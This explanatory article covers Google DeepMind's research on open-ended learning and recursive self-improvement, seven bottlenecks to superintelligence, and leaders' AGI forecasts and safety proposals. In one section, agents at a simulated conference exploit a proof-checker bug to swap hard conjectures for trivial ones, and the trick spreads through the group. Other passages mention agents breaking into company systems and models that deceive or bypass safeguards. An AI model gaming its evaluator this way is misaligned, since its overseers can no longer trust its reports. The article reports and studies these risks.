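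Two minutes gives an agent little time to practise anything difficult. To turn an endless supply of worlds into an endless curriculum, something also has to choose tasks at the right level and judge whether the agent has done them. Hughes and colleagues suggest that other AI models could do the judging.

The company improved the agent in November 2025 with SIMA 2, which runs on Gemini and gets better at difficult tasks by trying them several times, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called it an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had failed. He was open-minded about its use in robotics but said, in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

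### Learning from the real world

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, including actions in the real world. They expect the data agents gather this way to far exceed the human data that AI uses today, and they call the coming period the "era of experience".

One of their examples is a health assistant. A chatbot usually has short conversations and carries little from one to the next. An assistant connected to a person's fitness tracker could follow their sleep and activity for months and learn which advice helped. If the person asked to get fitter, a neural network would turn that goal into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The person could also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use these reports to correct the reward over time.

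The most important part of the proposal is the source of the reward. People often train language models by judging whether an answer looks good, before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits what a model can learn, because the model isn't rewarded for a good idea that the judge underrates. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which depend on what happens in practice. People can still supply these, for example by reporting whether a cake was tasty after eating it, rather than guessing from the recipe.

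Hughes and colleagues instead want language models to guide the search, precisely because those models have learned what people find interesting. Grounded rewards cannot fully replace such guidance. An agent can measure a new material's strength to learn whether an experiment worked, but there are far too many possible materials to try, and human knowledge is the obvious way to narrow them down.

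Silver and Sutton also see a possible safety benefit in learning from the physical world, because it takes time. Even a drug designed by AI must go through lengthy trials, and they suggest that such delays might act as a "natural brake" on self-improvement. The delays would probably slow AI research itself the least, because most of its experiments run on computers.

### Objections to the programme

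Whether a system is open-ended can seem to depend on the observer rather than the system. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that keeps designing new aircraft. A human student would call the machine open-ended because its designs are new to the student and can be learned from. The machine would not be open-ended to a mouse, which could not learn anything from the designs, or to a brilliant alien engineer, who would not find them new.

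The researchers accept this but point out that the question has a definite answer for any given observer. An experimenter could ask people to predict a system's next results and record whether their errors rise and fall in the right way. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all sufficiently good reasoners might eventually agree. This suggestion is less useful because it relies on an idealised method of prediction that no person or computer can fully carry out.

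The choice of observer is a bigger problem for the paper's claim that open-endedness is essential for superhuman intelligence. A system that gets too far ahead of people is no longer open-ended for them, because they can't learn from what it does. This already happens to average Go players, who at some point in AlphaZero's training can no longer use its play to improve their own. So a superintelligence could keep making discoveries and still not count as open-ended for any human observer. Hughes and colleagues recognise this and argue that a system worth building must be one people can keep learning from. That is a sensible goal, but it makes open-endedness for humans a requirement for useful and safe superintelligence, not for superintelligence in general.

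Interestingness is also hard to score. Under the definition, an artefact's interesting features are those that the observer's measure of error takes into account. Someone has to choose that measure, and a poor one would give as much weight to a research paper's font as to its argument. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

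The main proposed solution is to let language models judge what people would find new and worthwhile. This is practical, and some early evidence suggests that such models can pick useful tasks for an agent to practise. But a language model learns its judgment from the same human data that the system is supposed to go beyond, so it may reject the most original ideas. The co-scientist's tournament has a similar weakness, and the company's later work on superintelligence treats the lack of good feedback, the evaluation problem, as a central obstacle.

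Another objection is that the training data is no longer really fixed. Companies regularly retrain their models on new material, including some from the models' own conversations. Hughes and colleagues concede this but see the practice as a step toward what they recommend. Language models now commonly learn by reinforcement learning as well as from human text. The famous proofs of 2026 therefore cannot show how far human data alone would have taken AI.

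The safety problem is more serious, because an open-ended system is hard to predict by design. Researchers can try to control an ordinary reinforcement learning agent by changing its objective, but an open-ended system may have no clear objective to change. People would want it to produce results they had not thought of, some of which could be dangerous, and they cannot supervise discoveries they do not understand. The system might also pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which would matter far more in the real world than in a simulation.

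Hughes and colleagues discuss all of these risks and treat solving them as a minimum requirement. They suggest building systems that teach people about their discoveries and point out unexpected results that may be important. But they say that steering such a system without losing its open-endedness is an unsolved problem. They also expect that some failures can't be foreseen, so they want developers and governments to be able to detect new problems and respond quickly.

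Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long-running agents would give people fewer chances to step in, and that AI which no longer reasons in human ways may be harder to interpret. They are more hopeful about correction, because an agent that learns from experience could notice that people were worried or upset and change its behaviour, and people could adjust a badly chosen reward before it did much harm. Silver and Sutton admit that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. Correction also depends on early mistakes being small and visible, which is less likely if people do not understand what the agent is doing.

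### Where the researchers went

Some of the best-known people behind these ideas now work on them at other companies. Silver left Google DeepMind to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Drawing on company records, Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the investor Geordie Rose, a friend of Silver's, set up the company in November 2025, and that Silver became a director in January 2026, after officially leaving Google DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest ever seed investment.

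By September, four more of Silver's former colleagues had joined Ineffable. Three had worked with him on AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II, and one of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, had also worked on earlier research that led to AdA. Google still has a commercial link to the company. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reported in June that Ineffable had chosen Google Cloud to supply the chips for its "superlearners".

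Tim Rocktäschel, who is listed last on the open-endedness paper and co-wrote Promptbreeder and Genie, left Google DeepMind to co-found Recursive Superintelligence with Richard Socher, the chief executive of the search company You.com. Socher described the plan to Axios in January 2026, before the company had a public name. "AI is code, and AI can code," he said, adding that closing that loop correctly could automate the scientific method. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reported in July that the company had raised $650 million and committed about two-thirds of it to a multi-year contract for Amazon's computing power. Recursive said it would not sign a smaller deal.

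Researchers who worked on Genie have also left to found Emulate, a company that builds world models. In September, Emulate was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026), *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.

Google DeepMind still has the Genie and SIMA projects, and it released Genie 4 after these departures. Raia Hadsell, who worked on Genie 2, was one of the three people who announced Genie 4. The company has also looked into models that keep learning after training, which is close to what Silver and Sutton proposed. Hassabis told Axios in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild", but he cautioned that the real world is "way messier, way more complicated" than a game such as chess.

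## The company's own theory of how self-improvement could run or stall

Open-ended learning is only one way AI might get beyond human level. *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026 and have since revised, covers a wider range, with four routes from AGI to ASI. Genewein presents the same four in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay of 19 November 2026 for the DeepMind Institute, where the company publishes essays on AI and society. Genewein writes there that the period beyond AGI is moving from a subject of philosophical speculation to one for research and governance.

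### Four routes to superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is one of the routes. Another is scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. AI could also advance through a new paradigm, such as chips that imitate neurons, or through large groups of agents that organise themselves like a company or a market. The routes can overlap. For example, scaling would become cheaper if AI found a better algorithm.

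Superintelligence might arrive without recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues imagine that models stop improving at human level, at a time when there is only enough effective compute to run 1,000 copies. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If it kept growing tenfold a year, there would be enough for 10,000 copies after one year. After five years, there would be enough for 100 million copies, or for 1 million running a hundred times as fast. Whether that would amount to superintelligence depends on how well the copies work together, and nobody yet knows which problems large groups of agents can solve better than single ones.

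### Three kinds of self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive self-improvement into three kinds, each modelled on a way in which human abilities have grown.

"Genetic" self-improvement changes the AI's design, including its code, its training method and the chips it runs on. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tile sizes is an example. Genewein and colleagues think such changes could matter much more for AI than genetic change has mattered for humans since our species appeared, because AI can rewrite code in minutes while people cannot quickly rewrite their own genes.

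"Memetic" self-improvement works through data, much as human culture works through books and tools. An AI system spends computing time on a hard problem and produces a proof, a program or a worked answer that saves effort the next time. A company can also train its next model on such results. AlphaZero improved in this way without any change to its design. Its searches found better moves, and its neural network learned from them. AlphaProof later improved in much the same way.

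"Cooperative" self-improvement comes from the division of labour. Specialists do a job with fewer resources, and a group can use what it saves to support more specialists. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, however many physics books he owned. In a group of AI agents, one might specialise in writing kernels and another in planning experiments, and the computing they saved would be used to run more specialists. Today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel, because their specialisation is often superficial. The co-scientist's agents, for instance, are all versions of Gemini with different instructions.

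Genewein and colleagues are most confident that AI is already improving through code and designs, where people still take part. They think that improvement through data "may also be at play already", because companies now let models reason at length before answering and can train later models on the results. They leave open whether cooperation will ever play a major role in AI.

### The growth arithmetic

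Effective compute grows for three reasons. Better chips have increased the computing power that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so researchers need only a third as much computing to reach the same performance. Multiplying these gives

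1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten.

At ten times a year, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in four years, but small changes in the yearly rates compound. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would raise the total to more than 250,000-fold. If instead investment stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the total would be only about 400-fold.

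Algorithms that become three times as efficient in a year improve by 1% roughly every three days. AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a new kernel that cut Gemini's training time by 1%, was therefore a very small part of the overall trend.

AI's ability may not rise in proportion to effective compute. Each equal step forward might take ten times as much effective compute as the last, in which case AI would advance steadily rather than explosively. Genewein and colleagues consider the question unsettled, though they note that scores on many recent tests have risen at an accelerating rate.

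### When growth runs away

Tenfold growth every year is exponential, because the rate stays the same. Recursive self-improvement could make growth faster than exponential, since better AI would raise the rate itself. A simple equation shows the difference. Let *x* be the level of AI, *t* be time, and

*dx*/*dt* = *x*<sup>k</sup>.

The left side is the speed of progress. The number *k* measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress, so doubling *x* multiplies the speed by 2<sup>k</sup>.

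If *k* is 1, an AI that is twice as good makes progress twice as fast. The solution is *x* = *x*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>t</sup>, where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the starting level. This growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time.

If *k* is 2 and *x* starts at 1, the solution is

*x* = 1/(1 − *t*).

AI reaches level 2 at time 1/2, level 4 at time 3/4 and level 8 at time 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit before time 1. This is hyperbolic growth, and the point at which *x* becomes infinite is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Any *k* above 1 eventually produces a singularity, which comes at time 10 if *k* = 1.1 and the start is the same. If *k* is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

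Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect limits to slow growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve. Multiplying the right side of the equation by (1 − *x*/*M*) adds such a limit, where *M* is the highest level that the available chips, energy and other resources allow. While *x* is small compared with *M*, this factor is close to 1 and has little effect. As *x* approaches *M*, progress slows toward zero.

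This makes forecasting hard, because two curves with very different limits can look almost the same at first. Genewein and colleagues add that *k* may effectively change as research gets harder or AI becomes more useful. They describe a race between forces that speed progress up and forces that slow it down, and the gap between them is difficult to measure early on.

### The list of bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop progress, and suggest what might counter each:

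| Bottleneck | How it could hold AI back | Possible counter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Companies run out of good new training material | Simulations, practice by trial and error, and answers improved by longer reasoning |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient chips and algorithms |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods cannot reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
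| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers that choose better experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning from raw data and experiments, or working in large groups |
| Evaluation problem | No test gives fast, general and reliable feedback beyond human level | AI that writes tests and helps people judge results |
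| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or the public restrain AI after accidents or other harm | Economic and military competition |

They treat the importance of each bottleneck as an open research question. The evidence on data, for example, is mixed. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse, but AlphaZero became superhuman by training on its own games. It had a reliable way to tell good moves from bad ones, and a company that wants to train models on their own output needs a similar way to judge that output.

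### The evaluation problem

Any system that improves itself needs a way to measure which changes are improvements. A running time or a game result is enough for a narrow system, but progress toward general superintelligence needs a much broader measure. That measure would have to give frequent, detailed feedback on general ability, keep working when people can no longer judge the answers, and expand as quickly as the AI improves. Genewein and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem and one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

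In the mildest failure, AI gets top marks on every test and the scores are no longer a useful guide. In a worse one, it learns to exploit the tests. Developers design automated evaluators for the behaviour they expect, but a group of agents with a lot of computing power and a strong incentive to score well may find behaviour that the evaluators miss.

Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents ran into difficulty, one found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats or get the experimenters to step in. A single bug made this cheating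 possible, even though proof checking is one of the most reliable kinds of automated evaluation.

Paglieri's team thinks the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been given those powers. Genewein and colleagues see some promise in this, but such referees would also have to resist persuasion and collusion by the agents they were watching.

Another approach is to have AI create the tests. Systems could compete against each other, as chess programs do, or one system could set problems for another to solve. Such contests are hard to turn into a practical measure of general intelligence, since a system might become very good only at the contests. Researchers could instead give AI an open-ended goal, such as making scientific discoveries. Success would be harder to fake, but discoveries are rare, so the feedback would be slow and noisy.

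Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, suggest getting more of the feedback from commerce. They argue that AI lacks information that somebody can check independently, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. They also want more predictable websites and services for agents to work with, because an agent with a 90% chance of success at each of six steps will complete all six only 53% of the time. Their list of bottlenecks from *From AGI to ASI* has only six items and omits the evaluation problem, so Genewein and colleagues may have added that problem in their revision.

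Ding and Wang's proposal would help with tasks such as buying supplies, and they limit their claim to tasks whose results can be checked economically, physically or by several parties. Knowing that a shipment arrived does not help a laboratory decide whether a new training method is better. Both work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces and would benefit if those marketplaces became a main source of training data.

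The evaluation problem is probably a bigger obstacle to superintelligence than to faster AI research. A laboratory can keep cutting the cost of training by optimizing narrow metrics such as running time, and use the savings for more experiments. But eventually someone has to judge whether the new model is better overall, and a poor metric could steer the next round of improvement in the wrong direction.

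### Harder research and slow experiments

Research tends to get harder as a field matures, because people make the easy discoveries first. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

Training more people takes years and costs a lot, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers far sooner. Genewein and colleagues reason that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, this would take about 15 months at the same cost. They concede that this is slightly too generous, because part of the tenfold growth comes from higher spending. Without that part, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase takes just under two years. That is still very fast, and they conclude that the increasing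 difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly once AI can do research well.

This may be too optimistic. Research gets harder as discoveries accumulate, regardless of how much time passes. If AI made AI research ten times as fast, it would also use up the easy discoveries ten times as fast. The extra researchers would help only if their numbers and ability grew faster than the difficulty of the work, which in the equation means keeping *k* from falling too low.

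The calculation also covers only the thinking. AI researchers would still have to run experiments, often larger and larger ones, and wait for the results. If half of a project's time goes on thinking and half on experiments, making the thinking instantaneous would only double the project's speed. Better hypotheses could reduce the number of experiments, and faster computers could shorten some of them, but even the cleverest researcher has to wait for a new chip factory to be built or a chemical reaction to finish.

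The abstraction barrier could make such delays matter more. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, argues that AI may need direct experience of the physical world to form truly new concepts. If so, self-improvement might eventually go no faster than ordinary experimental science. But many advances in AI may not require such concepts, so the barrier could limit how far AI gets without slowing it much at first.

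### A deliberately open conclusion

Genewein and colleagues do not predict whether the forces driving self-improvement will outweigh those slowing it. With low confidence, they think AI will probably either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. They think AI is unlikely to stop at exactly human level, because that would require several of the bottlenecks to be hard limits. They say they cannot rule out an intelligence explosion through recursive self-improvement, or easily dismiss ASI within a decade or two.

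Some coverage was less cautious. Koumpouras (2026), in *Google Deepmind*, reported on the November essay for a Greek technology site under the headline claim that AI would soon cross a critical threshold.

Genewein and colleagues cite two works on narrower questions. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantitative model to examine the economic conditions under which automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, takes the sceptical side, and Genewein and colleagues cite it when they concede that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. The disagreement is about whether *k* in the equation can rise above 1 and, if so, for how long.

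*From AGI to ASI* gives no estimate of *k*. Genewein and colleagues think there is no historical precedent from which to calculate one, so they propose measuring each kind of self-improvement separately and looking for patterns that would show early where each kind will level off. Until those measurements exist, their theory is compatible with almost any outcome. It is more useful as a list of things to measure than as support for the company's claims about self-improvement.

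The theory also assumes that researchers will solve safety and alignment problems well enough. Genewein and colleagues make this assumption to focus on technology, and they stress that success is far from certain. They acknowledge that failure could slow progress, because a laboratory could not make good use of AI researchers it could not control.

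## What its leaders say about timelines, closing the loop and racing

Genewein and colleagues did not name a year for AGI, but the company's leaders have given several dates, which have moved closer over time. In January 2026 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, and by October he expected it in two to three. During those months he also warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, and that companies were racing to build it with too little time for safety.

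### What the forecasters mean by AGI

People who predict AGI in the same year may mean very different systems by it. Hassabis's July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes Hassabis's demanding "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis also counts working robotics as part of AGI.

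Shane Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist, describes more than one level of AGI in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Minimal AGI can do the kinds of cognitive task that most people can do, while full AGI is closer to what Hassabis means by AGI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks about a model that can do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set a date for something narrower, an automated AI researcher. Such a system would matter a great deal for self-improvement but might still fail Hassabis's test.

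### The forecasts in order

- May 2023: Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", Fortune (2023) reported.
- January 2025: Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost all tasks within two to three years, according to Kanchwala.
- Later in 2025: Amodei said in Paris that his Nobel-level model would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Both figures come from the World Economic Forum transcript of their debate at Davos the following January.
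- April 2025: Google DeepMind researchers anticipated "exceptional AGI" before the end of the decade, in a safety paper that AI News quoted. They meant a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.
- Late 2025: Altman said that OpenAI was building its automated researcher for March 2028, Axios reported. Hassabis told Axios that AGI was five to ten years away.
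- December 2025: Legg repeated his long-standing forecast of even odds by 2028, this time specifying minimal AGI. He expected full AGI within a decade.
- January 2026: At Davos, Hassabis said that his timeline had not really changed, and later gave it as five to ten years. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer".
- April 2026: Hassabis saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to a Chinese report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).
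- May 2026: Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he expected AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reported that he now saw 2029 as a possibility.
- July 2026: Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* summarises an interview in which he was more specific. Altman said that people were already living in the singularity, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.
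- September 2026: Legg said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, as Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported.
- October 2026: Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

### Whether the company still expects AGI later than its rivals do

Some of this movement is only the passing of time, since a forecast date of 2030 is five years away in 2025 and four in 2026. Converting the forecasts into calendar years removes that effect. In January 2026, Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years meant 2031 to 2036, and Amodei's of one to two years meant 2027 to the start of 2028. Amodei's range ended three years before Hassabis's began. Hassabis's October forecast means late 2028 to late 2029. If Amodei has not changed his forecast, the gap is now about nine months.

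How far Hassabis has moved depends on which of his earlier statements one starts from. At Davos he gave two that do not quite fit together. He said he was still on the same kind of timeline as in 2025, when he had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but he also gave a range of five to ten years. That range starts in 2031, so it leaves out the half of likely outcomes in which AGI arrives earlier. He has moved by a year or two from the 50% forecast and by two to six years from the five-to-ten-year range. Kanchwala also notes that the press has reported Hassabis's earlier forecasts inconsistently.

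Both comparisons point the same way, though, and "longer timelines" no longer describes the company well. It was a fair description of Hassabis until early 2026. It never fitted Legg as well, because his even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 are an early forecast, although minimal AGI is an easier target than Amodei's Nobel-level model. Hassabis may now be more optimistic than Legg about the harder target, since Legg's latest published figure for full AGI is still "within a decade".

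A bigger difference from OpenAI remains in how the leaders describe the present. At Google's developer conference in May, Hassabis said that people would one day look back and see that they had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity". He explained at Stanford that he meant the new era around the arrival of AGI, and that much work remained before it. Altman, who also wasn't using the word in its mathematical sense, describes the world as already in the singularity.

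In May, Hassabis gave reasons for his growing confidence. He said in the conversation McDowell published that AI agents had become genuinely useful in people's work that year, and that several things he had thought were further off were coming together. He told Axios he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. These are the impressions of a well-informed insider, and he did not support them with a measurement that others could check.

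### The Davos debate on closing the loop

Hassabis and Amodei disagreed about dates at Davos mainly because they disagreed about how soon AI could take over building AI. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired the discussion.

Amodei's short forecast depends on recursive self-improvement, driven by models that are good at coding and AI research. He said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced. He thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months. He conceded that AI could not speed up every part of the loop, because factories still have to make the chips and training a model takes time, but he found it hard to see how the process could take longer than a few years.

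Hassabis accepted part of this. He said AI was already helping with coding and some research, and that he could "definitely see" self-improvement working in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. He was less sure about the natural sciences, which need experiments, and about robotics, where physical hardware could limit how fast a system improves itself. He also thought AI still lacked some of the creativity science needs.

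He then said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop "that we're all working on" could close without a human in it. He thought this was possible, though in messier fields a company might need AGI first.

Amodei and Hassabis disagree mainly about that last point. Amodei thinks companies will reach AGI through the loop. If Hassabis is right, AGI would make a fully closed loop possible in some fields, so that loop cannot be the way to reach AGI. Progress toward AGI would then depend on other ideas. In the last minutes of the debate, which appear in Versolexis' *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis said that if self-improvement did not deliver enough by itself, researchers would need advances such as world models and systems that keep learning after their training. Amodei thought the most important thing to watch over the next year was AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis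 agreed and said they were keeping in close touch about it.

Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety for the World Economic Forum, used "closing the loop" more loosely when he introduced the debate. He said it happens when an AI agent acts, looks at the result and adjusts. Many ordinary coding agents do that, whereas Hassabis and Amodei were talking about something much rarer.

In May, Hassabis told Axios that companies' use of coding agents amounted to "soft self-improvement", because the agents made engineers much more productive. He said that all the leading laboratories were focused on a stronger kind of self-improvement, which would clearly speed up their research but also bring risks. In August, Axios reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

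Some of Hassabis's colleagues are more enthusiastic. Mostafa Dehghani, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the staff who welcome a closed loop, and in November Kavukcuoglu described self-improvement as a reason for the company's progress. Hassabis expects the same benefits, but he usually mentions the risks as well.

### Losing control

Hassabis has three worries, and he has explained some much better than others. The worry most relevant to self-improvement is that people might lose control of the AI.

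One of two major risks Hassabis named at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was that autonomous systems would do things nobody intended as they became smarter and more independent, according to Mugglehead's *Google DeepMind CEO warns of peril should we lose control* (2026). In his July essay, he wrote that the world would need robust safeguards to keep control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". The DeepMind Institute, which he directs with Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave a similar warning about future self-improving systems when it opened in September.

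None of these statements explains how control would be lost. At Davos, Hassabis said that the risks of a closed loop deserved discussion and that he was sure the conversation would get to them. When Minton Beddoes later asked about models that deceive people, he talked about bad actors and competition and did not return to the loop. The basic danger is presumably that if nobody approves the steps, nobody can catch a bad one before the next system inherits it. But Hassabis has not said which steps he thinks people should keep, or what evidence would make him willing to give one up.

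He was more concrete in October, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems in a series of incidents. At a summit in Dublin he called the incidents "early warning shots", The News International reported in *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought the damage had been limited because today's systems are not very powerful, and that more serious incidents could follow within a year or two. His warning was about agents that escape their limits, which could happen with or without recursive self-improvement, though faster improvement would leave less time to fix the security problems.

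### Misuse

The other major risk Hassabis named in India was that people would use useful AI technology for harmful ends. He calls AI a dual-purpose technology and says he and his colleagues have thought about this since they founded DeepMind.

In July, Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models could have today's most dangerous hacking abilities, along with much graver biological and nuclear ones (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). No government can recall a model once a company has released it for anyone to download. Hassabis added that the more powerful models the big companies keep to themselves would also be dangerous.

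Eighteen months from July 2026 is the beginning of 2028, earlier than any date he has given for AGI. His forecasts therefore imply that the world will have to deal with serious misuse before AI matches people at everything.

### A race that nobody can leave

Hassabis has explained his third worry best. He said at Stanford that AI companies are in "a prisoners' dilemma", a problem from game theory in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

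Suppose two companies each decide whether to take time over safety or to hurry. In each pair of made-up numbers below, the first is how well company A does and the second is how well company B does.

| | B takes its time | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes its time | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by hurrying, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B takes its time, and 1 instead of 0 if B hurries. The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither hurried. Good intentions do not help, because a company that slows down alone gets 0.

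Hassabis described two simultaneous races, one between companies and one between countries, including the United States and China. He called the competition between companies "pretty life or death". He thinks the technical safety problems are very tractable if the best researchers have time to work on them together, but he fears they won't have that time because of the races. In July, he wrote that progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology.

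He told the Stanford audience that, if he had a magic wand, he would have had scientists build AGI in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, where they could criticise each other's work and understand each step before taking the next. AGI might then have taken ten years longer, but the public would not have had to wait for the benefits, because the researchers could have used parts of the technology to build specialised systems such as AlphaFold. Chatbots ended that plan by turning general AI into a valuable product that companies could improve by spending more money.

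### What Hassabis proposes

At Davos and in India, Hassabis called for minimum international safety standards. In his July essay he went further and asked the United States to set up a standards body for the most advanced models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not it was openly released. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The companies would provide most of the money, enough to hire leading experts and run large-scale tests.

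At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every three months. Eventually they would write their own tests and keep them secret, so companies could not train their models to pass. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

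Hassabis told Axios that he had discussed the plan with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival laboratories, and that he wanted the body working before the end of 2026. Amodei had proposed something stricter, a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

To judge this plan using the prisoners' dilemma, suppose the body could impose a penalty of 2 on any company that hurries. A would then do better to take its time whether B does the same (3 instead of 2) or hurries (0 instead of −1). The same holds for B, so both companies would take their time. The first stage of the plan is voluntary and imposes no such penalty, so it would not solve the problem Hassabis describes. He hopes the title of "frontier lab" will carry enough prestige to attract companies anyway. The compulsory stage would do more, but it would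 apply only to developers that want to sell in the United States.

Several critics noticed a more specific weakness in how the plan handles self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) collects their responses in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Eli Tyre asked whether a company would be exempt if it never released a model and used it only to develop more powerful AI. Aaron Scher made the same point and argued that much of the danger lies in such internal use. A test before release would come too late to catch a problem in a closed loop, because the model would already have helped to build its successor. This seems to be the proposal's biggest weakness, given that Hassabis lists recursively self-improving systems among the reasons for it. The power to coordinate a slowdown might cover internal work, but he does not explain how anyone would verify that companies had slowed down.

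Others thought the plan did not go far enough. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed Hassabis's description of the moment but complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a test showed that a model was dangerous. Connor Leahy wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence instead of letting the industry regulate itself. Mowshowitz thought the proposal was good as far as it went and called it "the least you could do". Jack Clark of Anthropic, however, praised it.

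Hassabis has since sounded warier of regulation. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that the wrong rules would be worse than none. Kanchwala thinks this fits badly with his warnings in Dublin the week before. The two are easier to reconcile given his argument at Stanford that any rule written two years earlier would almost certainly be wrong by now. In Dublin he asked for a certification process that could change quickly with the technology and match the level of risk. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports that he wanted a balance between regulating AI and taking its opportunities. He favours tests that experts can revise and opposes detailed laws that lock in today's understanding.

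### What he does not offer to do alone

Hassabis said at Davos that a slightly slower pace than even his own forecast might be good, so that society could get the transition right. He added that this would take coordination. Amodei said he too would prefer Hassabis's timeline, and Minton Beddoes replied that "you could just slow down."

Amodei said Anthropic could not slow down alone because other countries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. The competition would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, and he was confident the two of them could work it out.

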